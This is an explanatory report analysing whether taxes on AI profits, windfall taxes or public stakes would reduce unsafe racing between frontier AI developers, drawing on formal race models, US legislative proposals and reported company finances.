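# Would taxing AI profits slow dangerous racing between developers?

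## The argument for taxing the prize, and what it assumes

A handful of companies and state laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general AI systems. These frontier developers compete to reach each new level of capability first. Some people propose a tax on AI profits to reduce the dangers of that competition. They reason that if the winner expects to earn a fortune, a government that promises in advance to take a large part of it gives every developer less reason to hurry or skip safety work.

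The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri have made this case with a formal model of the race, in which taxation is one way to reduce what the competitors stand to gain. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI catastrophe, have argued that investors will stop funding the riskiest work if AI profits are capped or heavily taxed. They also concede that developers abroad might carry on, and that safety research could lose funding too. The argument is rare in legislatures. Politicians have proposed many taxes on AI, but nearly always to pay for something.

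### Why developers might rush

The prize is whatever money, power or standing the winner gains over the losers. A tax can take only the money. The lead is the difference in capability between the first developer and the second. A developer is racing dangerously when it spends less time or money on safety than it would if no rival could overtake it.

In a hypothetical case, two equally capable developers compete for a purely financial prize of $100bn, and each can either take care or rush. If both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, its chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. A developer that rushes also takes on an expected loss of $6bn from accidents, lawsuits and lost customers.

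If both developers are careful, each can expect $50bn. A developer that rushes alone can expect $54bn (60 − 6), so each has a reason to rush. If one rushes, the other can expect $40bn by staying careful or $44bn by rushing too. Both therefore rush, and each can expect $44bn instead of $50bn. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

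Now let the government take half of the winner's receipts. Two careful developers expect $25bn each, and rushing alone brings 30 − 6 = 24, so neither has a reason to try it. Even against a rival that rushes, care brings 20 and rushing 19. Both take care. Write P for the prize, d for the gain in the chance of winning, c for the cost of rushing and t for the tax rate, and a developer rushes whenever

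d × (1 − t) × P > c

With these numbers the left side is larger as long as t stays below 40%.

The industry may be in something like the untaxed trap. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

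In the invented case, a tax changes how careful the developers are, but their speed isn't considered. Speed and care can change independently. Suppose a developer spends $10bn a year, $1bn of it on safety. A tax frightens its funders, its budget falls to $8bn, and its next system arrives later. If management made part of the cut by halving safety spending, safety's share of the budget falls from 10% to about 6%, and the developer is both slower and more reckless. Conversely, a company with plenty of cash may train a model at full speed and then hold it back for months of testing.

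### Five premises

The good outcome above depends a lot on the choice of numbers. The argument applies to real developers only if five assumptions are true.

1. *The gap between winning and losing drives corner-cutting.* The gap is how much better a developer thinks it is to win than to see a rival build a safe system. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who built an early model of an AI race, call it enmity and write it e. A developer that would be nearly as happy with a rival's safe success has little to gamble for. But if developers cut corners because they think the danger is small, a narrower gap won't make them more careful.

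2. *The gap consists mostly of taxable money.* Suppose that $30bn of the $100bn prize is really power and prestige. The tax rate that stops the rush then climbs from 40% to about 57%. If more than $60bn lies out of the tax collector's reach, no rate stops it, not even 100%.

3. *A tax announced today lowers what developers and their funders expect to keep.* The payoff lies years away. Investors have to believe that no later government will repeal the tax, that the company cannot move its profits abroad, and that the legal definition of profit will still catch the money when it comes.

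4. *No other money or motive fills the hole.* If private investors withdraw, a government might step in, or an established technology company that wants to protect its existing business. The developer may also care little about profit. A win-maximiser spends as much as its funding allows to raise its chance of winning, so a tax can slow it only through its funders, who must expect to get their money back. That condition is the break-even constraint.

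5. *A smaller stake or a slower pace makes the outcome safer.* The invented case fixed the cost of rushing at $6bn. Suppose instead that this cost consists of future profit, because an accident would wreck the very business the winner hoped to own. A 50% tax then halves the cost of rushing as well as the reward, and the developer rushes exactly as before. A slower pace has its own hazard: if the tax falls only on the leader, its lead shrinks, and with it the time it can afford to spend on testing.

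Each of these assumptions can hold in part, in which case the tax works in part. The second and fourth look weakest, because both depend on what people want and who else has money, which a tax authority doesn't control.

### What a tax on profits can look like

The term "profits tax" covers several different instruments. An ordinary corporate tax falls on profit after costs, and a company that makes a loss gets no refund but can deduct the loss from later profits. Under a pure tax on net profit, the state shares losses at the same rate as gains. A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits above a set level or rate of return. A tax on winnings takes a share of the winner's receipts, with no deduction for the cost of the race. With a public ownership stake, the state holds shares and gains or loses with the other owners.

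To compare them, we assume that the prize is still $100bn, that each of the two developers spends $40bn on the race, and that every rate is 50%, far above the actual US corporate rate of 21%. We also assume that the windfall tax exempts the first $20bn of profit, and that the state takes its half of the shares without paying for them, after the owners have spent their money on the race.

| Instrument (figures in $bn) | Winner ends with | Loser ends with | Difference |
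|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 60 | −40 | 100 |
| Ordinary corporate tax | 30 | −40 | 70 |
| Tax on net profit, losses shared | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| Windfall tax above $20bn | 40 | −40 | 80 |
| Tax on winnings | 10 | −40 | 50 |
| Public stake of one half | 10 | −40 | 50 |

All of these taxes narrow the gap between winning and losing, though the windfall tax narrows it least. The tax on winnings and the pure tax on net profit narrow it equally, but under the tax on net profit the state also pays half of every extra dollar that a developer puts into the race. A company can also adopt a windfall clause without any law requiring it, committing in advance to give away a share of profits above a very high threshold.

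Companies can pay less than the headline corporate tax rate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, cites estimates that Google's owner, Alphabet, paid an effective federal rate of 7.9% and Meta 3.6%. American pre-tax corporate earnings grew by 30% in a year while receipts from profit taxes collapsed, partly because recent changes let firms write off more of their investment, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*. Such write-offs reduce taxes most for the companies that are building fastest.

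### What politicians have proposed, and why

In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill without co-sponsors to tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the money would pay for worker programmes, support for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. Kelly complains that the public cannot count on corporations to share the gains, but his fund depends on those corporations making high profits, which is hard to reconcile with any wish to shrink the prize.

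In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, proposed a bill to give the public a stake in AI companies. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the stock of every company that reaches $200m in annual AI sales. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that Sanders values the resulting public fund at nearly $7trn, and that a 5% annual dividend would pay each American more than $1,000. A seven-person commission would vote the shares.

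A one-time levy is limited as a brake on racing because someone who buys new shares in OpenAI after the transfer can expect to keep the full return on them, if she trusts Congress not to repeat the levy. The bill would therefore discourage new investment in large existing companies much less than the 50% figure suggests. A start-up below the $200m mark could still face the levy later, so for it the levy would work more like an announced tax on winnings.

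Slowing AI development is one of Sanders's aims. The American people "must have the ability to slow it down", he said in a statement quoted in Common Dreams's *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. However, he has in mind the commission's votes, which would slow development by controlling company decisions, whatever the size of the prize. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* estimates that the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

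Milder versions of public ownership have some unexpected supporters. President Trump has mused about government stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. According to TAG24, the White House is split over the use of such stakes. The Treasury secretary favours investment accounts for children and the commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund, so they are arguing about how to distribute gains.

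The same is true of most experts' lists of policy options. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment* (2026) includes a progressive corporate tax on profits per head, to protect jobs and federal revenue. Ramzanali's 34 options include a windfall tax, public ownership and higher corporate taxes. He also says that one purpose of AI taxes in general is to discourage "speculative investment", which is closer to the slowing argument than anything in Kelly's bill. Other proposals would not tax profits. Representative Greg Casar wants to tax the units of text that models process, and Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on the receipts of data centres. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports more taxation, arguing that AI may produce extreme inequality.

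The most direct reply to the slowing argument comes from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), he says that a tax would slow AI down and that development would then go elsewhere. He would rather have the decisions made in America than in China. Rounds assumes the slowing effect that the five premises have to establish, but worries about who would end up in the lead.

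A profits tax would at best slow the race, and Sanders and Casar chose a stronger tool to address it directly. Their bill of September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, and would temporarily halt work on certain advanced models. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, quoted Sanders as saying that when you race towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal ...".

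### Large revenues, larger bills

A tax on profits, whatever its form, would collect almost nothing today from the best-known independent laboratories. OpenAI took in $13.07bn in 2025 and lost $21bn, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published at the start of December and based on people familiar with the company's finances, reports that the expected cash burn for 2026 is about 80% more than OpenAI had earlier forecast. The company expects to burn another $40bn in 2027, even as revenue triples from $35bn to about $105bn.

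The longest forecast, from a July OpenAI presentation, was for negative free cash flow (the shortfall after running costs and investment) of $278bn from 2026 to 2030, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. These are press reports of internal figures, and OpenAI has published no accounts to check them against.

Anthropic is closer to making a profit than OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, found a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, but $72.4bn of that was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value. The operating loss was $693m, and the business generated $3.9bn in cash. Its finances looked much more like OpenAI's in 2025, when it had an operating loss of $8.06bn on revenue of $4.59bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter of 2026,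 Anthropic's operating loss was $567m, against roughly $13.5bn at OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore soon have profits to tax, although past losses would shelter some of them, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn.

Alphabet and Meta are the major exceptions because they build frontier systems and earn large profits from other businesses. A tax on company-wide profit would immediately take cash from them. For now, it could affect OpenAI and Anthropic only through people's expectations.

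Anthropic raised more than $100bn by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and at the start of December it was valued at about $1.4trn, Dina reports. Virtually all of that value reflects expected profits. If investors became certain of an extra 20% tax on all those profits, and nothing else changed, the company would be worth about a fifth less, or $1.1trn. To raise another $100bn, it would have to sell a stake of roughly 9% instead of 7%. Its founders would dislike that, but it would hardly stop the company from buying chips.

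OpenAI has less financial leeway. It has cut its current funding round from $30bn to $20bn and had raised only about $15bn of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). A credible tax on future profits would give hesitant investors another reason not to invest. But OpenAI still held more than $100bn in cash at the end of September, enough to cover more than two years of losses at the rate it forecasts for 2027.

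## How the size of the prize affects safety in models of an AI race

Researchers who model the race formally usually assume that a disaster destroys the prize itself, the less convenient case raised under the fifth premise, rather than adding a fixed cost like the $6bn in the example above. A tax can still make developers more careful, but only if it narrows the gap between winning and losing relative to everything a disaster would destroy. A flat tax on all profits usually doesn't narrow the gap in this relative sense.

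### The original model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

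A team receives 1 if it builds a safe system itself, 1 − e if a rival builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much of a capability gap a team can close by cutting safety. If μ is 0.1, a team facing a fully careful rival can overcome any gap by cutting its own safety from 1 to 0.9. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap.

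In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because the teams are in identical positions, all n choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find that s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth se, because the system works with probability s and the team then receives 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected benefit is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now more likely to fail, by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when benefit and cost are equal:

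se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If the two teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the risk would disappear.

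Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. They expect to lose, so they will rarely face the consequences of cutting safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% when teams know no capabilities, not even their own. It rises to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% when everyone knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is always the safest condition. Extra teams usually add to the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a crowded race is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that cut safety most.

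This model includes only the gap, e, with no earnings, taxes or prize whose size could vary. Armstrong and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A tax could also narrow it if part of the gap is money.

### Adding a tax

This report adds the following extension, which is not in their paper. Suppose a safe system gives every developer a benefit G, whoever builds it. New medicines, for example, would help the losers' staff as much as the winner's. The winner also gets a prize P, and the government takes a share t of it. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

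The winner then ends up with G + P(1 − t) and a loser with G. In the original model the winner's payoff is 1, so both amounts have to be divided by what the winner gets. The loser's payoff becomes G/(G + P(1 − t)), which has to equal 1 − e. Therefore

e = P(1 − t) / (G + P(1 − t))

The table shows the risk from each of the three formulas at different tax rates for two developers, with μ = 1, G = 1 and P = 4.

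| Tax on the prize | Gap e | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 25% | 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0% | 48% | 26% |

If no developer knows its own or its rivals' capability, a 50% tax cuts the risk by a third and a 75% tax removes it. But developers publish benchmark scores and can use each other's products, so they know a good deal about who is ahead. The other two columns are probably closer to their situation, and there a 75% tax leaves a risk of 42% or 56%. The risk remains because a developer that knows it is weak has little to lose from a gamble, even when it doesn't much mind losing.

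A larger prize increases the risk and makes a tax less effective. With P = 99 and no information, the untaxed risk is 49.5%, and a 50% tax reduces it only to 49.0%. After paying the tax, the winner still gets almost 50 times as much from the prize as from the shared benefit, so nearly all of its payoff depends on winning. Removing the risk would require a tax of about 99%.

In this version of the model, a 50% tax helps most when the prize is twice the shared benefit, cutting the risk of disaster from 25% to zero. Each further doubling of the prize halves the improvement, to 12.5 percentage points, then 6.25. This is a problem for advocates of the tax, because the expectation of enormous profits is what makes the race look so dangerous. The tax is also less effective with more competitors. With five developers and a prize four times the shared benefit (P = 4), a 50% tax lowers the risk from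 75% to 70%, and eliminating the risk takes a tax of about 94%.

It also matters what the shared benefit consists of. If G is zero, e equals 1 at every tax rate short of 100%, and the tax achieves nothing. If G consists of ordinary business profits that the government taxes at the same rate as the prize, (1 − t) appears in every term of the formula and cancels. A general corporate tax would then leave e where it was. The tax narrows the gap only because it takes from the winner something that it doesn't take from the losers. (Giving the revenue to the losers would narrow the gap further, while any part of P that is power or prestige escapes the tax.)

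So a tax is most likely to change the behaviour of developers with intermediate views. Developers who believe that safe AI will cure most diseases, whoever builds it, already have a small e and don't need a tax. Those who think a rival's victory would be worthless to them have an e close to 1, which no ordinary tax rate will change.

### How a tax can shrink the lead

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

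s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gamble.

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. A 50% tax on a prize of 4 lowers e to 0.667. If the lead stays at 0.4, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. But if the leader is the only developer with profits to tax today, and the loss of cash halves its lead to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. In that case the tax makes the race more dangerous, even though winning matters less to both developers.

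In general, the tax helps if it shrinks the lead by a smaller proportion than it shrinks e. Here e falls by a sixth, so the tax helps only if the lead stays at 0.33 or more.

The e in the formula is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to gamble. This makes a national tax look worse. If an American leader pays the tax and a foreign runner-up does not, the runner-up's e stays at 0.8. The risk then stays at 50% if the tax leaves the lead unchanged, and rises to 75% if the tax halves it. Senator Rounds's worry about development moving elsewhere therefore has a counterpart in the model, but only if the tax slows the leader.

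That proviso is an addition to the model, in which capability comes from luck and can't be bought. The tax could also have the opposite effect. If it made investors abandon the runner-up while the leader funded itself from existing cash, the lead would grow and the leader could take more safety precautions. Because profits are uneven today, the effect on the lead would depend on which company was ahead.

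### When the prize cancels out

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with an explicit final prize, B, which two developers need W rounds of work to reach. They also share some ordinary income, b, in each round. A safe developer pays a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer saves the cost and moves at a faster speed, v, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p if it is unsafe throughout. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, in which case it earns nothing that round.

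Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, rather than assuming that developers calculate an equilibrium. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

When the prize is very large, developers as a group earn more by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, but safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe work is 50% faster (v = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the developers would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

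Neither threshold contains the prize. The supplement to the paper shows why. An always-safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and none of it against an unsafe one. An always-unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, reaches it v times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Averaged per round and added up over the two kinds of rival, safe behaviour spreads when

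B/(2W) + ordinary income > (1 − p) × (3vB/(2W) + ordinary income)

If B/W is huge compared with ordinary income, the income terms hardly matter, and B/W cancels from both sides.

The prize nearly cancels out of this inequality, so taxing it has little effect unless the rate is very high. In one of their main examples, Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, income of 4 a round, a safety cost of 1, and a 50% chance of discovery. Always-safe behaviour then spreads if the risk of disaster is above 76.8%. Taxing the prize at 50% lowers that threshold to 75.9%, a 90% tax lowers it to 69%, and a 99% tax lowers it to 33%. If the government also took the same share of each round's income after costs, every payoff would shrink in proportion and the threshold wouldn't change.

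The size of the prize cancels out because a careless developer risks only the prize itself. It has no shared benefit like G to lose if it causes a disaster, so the tax does not change how careful it chooses to be.

Taxing the prize has the same effect as lengthening the race, because the inequality depends on the prize per round. Taking 99% of the prize is equivalent to making the race 100 times longer. At a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe developers dominate short races and safe ones dominate long ones. A tax on AI profits would therefore do more if developers thought the decisive breakthrough was still far away, but fewer people would see a need for the tax then.

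Han and colleagues also let a disaster hurt the safe rival. This makes little difference in short races, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one would lose the prize anyway. However, they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leads them to suggest encouraging risk-taking in some long races. That would be poor advice if a disaster could kill people who had no part in the race.

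### A recent model with a variable prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) comes closest to a direct test, because he varies the prize and calculates the risk. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate programming and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and decides how much to use to make its systems more capable. Moving slowly lowers the risk because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

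A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each company keeps a business of a certain value, which can be called K, and one of them also wins a prize, P. Getting there a year earlier multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan shows that a company will accept one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

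Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, P/(P + NK). In the baseline, π is one half, so the prize is worth as much as the three businesses together. The hurdle is 8.3% a month, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. The companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

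If the prize's share falls to a quarter, the companies cut that research to about 8% of their compute and the risk drops to 48.7%. If the share rises to three quarters, they put everything except the safety budget into research, and the risk is 81.4%. So in this model, a smaller prize makes the race slower and safer.

Gan doesn't include a tax, but his results can be used to estimate the effect of one. A tax on P alone would have to take two thirds of it to reduce the prize's share from a half to a quarter. A 50% tax would reduce the share to a third, which, by interpolation between his results, would lower the risk from 75% to a little under 60%. Taking the entire prize would lower the risk to 12%.

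The tax does much better here than in the model of Han and colleagues, but that depends on the prize being fairly modest. If P were worth nine times the three businesses together, its share of the total would be 90%, and a 50% tax would lower that only to 82%. The companies would still race as fast as they could, and the risk would stay at about 81%.

The tax also has to spare the businesses that the losers keep. In Gan's model, an ordinary tax that takes the same fraction of P and K doesn't change the prize's share, so it doesn't change anyone's speed. A windfall tax with a threshold just above K does slow the race. This partly reverses the comparison in the previous section, where a windfall tax narrowed the gap in dollars less than an ordinary corporate tax did. If these models are roughly right, anyone who wants a tax to slow the race should care more about the threshold than about the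 headline rate.

The risk figures deserve little weight. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that the companies race at the speed in that scenario. When he tries a starting risk of 25% instead, competition for the prize accounts for less of the danger, and removing that competition entirely lowers the risk to roughly 10%. Slowing down helps only because safety research makes progress in the meantime. Without that progress, delay would just add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and a tax that slowed everyone would increase the risk.

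A tax could also lead companies to speed up when a rival slows down slightly. Gan finds that when one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two slow down as well if P is more than three times K, but speed up if it is less. His baseline is exactly on that boundary, so a tax on the prize would push the industry below it. If one company cut back drastically in the untaxed baseline, its rivals would slow down too, reducing their research from 50% to 35% of compute.

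### Several survivors, and decisions that can change

In all the models so far, developers compete for a single prize, and each picks a way of working and sticks to it, except for the imitators in Han and colleagues' model. Real developers share a market, so OpenAI or Anthropic could keep earning money after the other built a better system. Real developers can also change course when they see danger or when a rival slows down.

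*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits throughout the race. Each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. Progress at the frontier may also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm can stop at any time but can't start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

A firm considering another step weighs the percentage by which the step would raise its future profits against the chance of losing them all. If the step would raise profits by 3% and the chance of disaster is 2%, the firm goes ahead. A flat 50% tax halves its profits with or without the step, so the gain is still 3% and the firm still goes ahead. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss taxes, but it follows from their model that a flat tax on all profit would leave the stopping point unchanged.

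In one of their examples, a larger market makes firms more cautious, contrary to the simple idea that more money always leads to more haste. Progress in this example reduces production costs, and firms with plenty of customers already have high profit margins, so a further cut in costs adds proportionally less to profit. With one set of values, competing firms continue to a technology level of up to 0.59 in a market of size 5 but stop immediately in a market of size 9. The result is specific to progress that cuts costs, and it would not hold if each advance opened up a much bigger market than the last.

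A tax with a threshold does affect these firms. Under the windfall tax from the previous section, 50% on profits above $20bn, a step that raises a firm's profit from $30bn to $33bn increases it by 10% before tax but only 6% after tax, from $25bn to $26.5bn. At a profit of $1trn, a 10% increase before tax is still 9.8% after it. The tax discourages further steps most when profits are just above the threshold and hardly at all when they are very large, as with the large prizes in the extended model.

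A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives firms more freedom by letting them race, pause or resume at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

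The results depend on how the danger compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, firms that start level with safety can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between the cutoffs, racing and moving in step with safety are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above the upper cutoff, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Neither formula includes the level of profit, so a flat tax wouldn't change these results either.

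A progressive tax could discourage racing in these models. In an example from the paper, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Suppose the danger is constant at 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety. This lies between the cutoffs, so the firms may race or hold back. A tax could be designed so that a 10% rise in profit before tax becomes roughly an 8% rise after it, at every level of profit. In effect, α would fall to 1.6 and β to 0.8, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The danger would then exceed the upper cutoff, so racing for ever would no longer be an equilibrium. No government has a tax like this, since the rate would have to keep rising as profits grew, but the example shows that the models don't rule out taxation in general as a way to slow racing.

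In this model, a shrinking lead can also be a step towards restraint. When safety isn't too far behind, a leader may choose to slow down until its rival catches up, because a rival that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. Both then advance at the speed of safety research. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a narrow lead forces the leader to gamble. The results differ because firms in the first model can see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms hide their progress until they release a product, a long enough delay can make restraint unsustainable at moderate levels of danger, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

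### Experiments

In models of an AI race, developers respond to incentives consistently, and a few experiments have begun to test how players actually behave. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play a race with a prize of 100. In each round, a player either works safely and advances by 1, at a cost, or works unsafely and advances by 1.5. The players don't know in advance how many rounds the race will last. Only the winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and unsafe rounds make this more likely.

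*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a similar race often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%. Players became less careful when they were behind. The rules may partly explain this, since a losing player has a strong reason to gamble if only the winner can suffer a setback. But the model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts this behaviour for weak teams that know they are weak, and it suggests that a tax could make development less safe if it left one developer behind. Both experiments vary the risk of a setback but not the prize, so they can't show whether players would be more careful if the prize were 50 instead of 100.

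## Whether a smaller prize keeps developers out of the race

Most of the models above assume a fixed group of developers and predict how careful or how fast they will be. But a tax might also persuade some developers not to race, or their funders to invest less. Naudé and Dimitri, in *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, recommend taxing AI because they fear a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can apply human-like intelligence to any problem. They worry that the winner might build an AGI whose aims conflict with human welfare.

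Their recommendation is based on a model they published in full in 2020. The model gives good reason to think that a tax would reduce spending on the race, but much less reason to think that it would make AGI unlikely. It doesn't describe how developers choose between speed and safety.

### A race in which everyone pays

The model is an all-pay contest, in which every developer pays for its research but only the winner gets anything back. A developer that does x units of research, against a rival that does y, builds AGI with probability

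a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success the developer could reach, however much it spent, and b is the technical difficulty. When b is large, even a developer with no rivals needs a lot of research to get close to a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a lone developer has a 25% chance of success after one unit of research, 33% after two and 40% after four. The race can also end with no winner.

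Each unit of research costs c, measured as a fraction of the prize. Naudé and Dimitri assume that developers are win-maximisers with a break-even constraint. Such a developer adds research until its expected winnings equal its costs:

a × x / (b + x + y) = c × x, so x + y = a/c − b

The developer's competition coefficient, a/c − b, is the total amount of research by both developers at which this developer breaks even. Beyond that total, it loses money on every unit of research.

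A developer with a higher coefficient can therefore drive the other out. Suppose the coefficients are 4 and 3. Once total research passes 3, the weaker developer can't cover its costs, but the stronger one can continue until the total reaches 4. In equilibrium, only the stronger one takes part. If the coefficients are equal, the two developers can split the total in any proportion. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will ever compete seriously for AGI. They find this reassuring because they think control becomes harder as the number of teams grows.

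### How a tax changes spending and success

A tax on winnings leaves the winner with 1 − t of the prize, so the competition coefficient becomes

(1 − t)a/c − b

Suppose that a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.1. With a prize of $100bn, as in the earlier examples, each unit of research costs $10bn. Without a tax, a lone win-maximiser does 4 units of research for $40bn. This gives it a 40% chance of the prize, so its expected winnings are also $40bn. A 50% tax cuts its research to 1.5 units and its chance of winning to 30%, and an 80% tax makes it leave the race.

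A profit-maximiser in the same position stops much sooner, when another unit of research would cost more than it adds to expected winnings. It does √((1 − t)ab/c) − b units of research, which is 1.24 without a tax and 0.58 at a 50% tax rate.

| Tax on winnings | Win-maximiser: units of research | Win-maximiser: chance of AGI | Profit-maximiser: units of research | Profit-maximiser: chance of AGI |
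|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 40% | 1.24 | 28% |
| 25% | 2.75 | 37% | 0.94 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 30% | 0.58 | 18% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.12 | 5% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Spending falls much faster than the chance of success because the first units of research are the most productive. A 50% tax cuts the win-maximiser's spending by 62.5% but its chance of success by only a quarter. The same tax cuts the profit-maximiser's spending by 53%. The win-maximiser cuts more because it had been buying a lot of research that barely improved its chances, and its funders stop paying for that research. Both developers leave the race at the same tax rate, 1 − bc/a, because at that rate even the first unit of research can't pay for itself.

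When the prize is much larger, a tax greatly reduces spending but has little effect on the outcome. If the prize is $1trn and a unit of research still costs $10bn, c falls to 0.01. A 50% tax then cuts a lone win-maximiser's spending from $490bn to $240bn, but lowers its chance of building AGI only from 49% to 48%. The tax would have to reach 98% to keep it out of the race. The models in the previous section had the same problem with very large prizes.

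### Developers that only want to win

The win-maximiser in the table has no interest in profit, but a 50% tax still cuts its research by more than half because its funders must break even.

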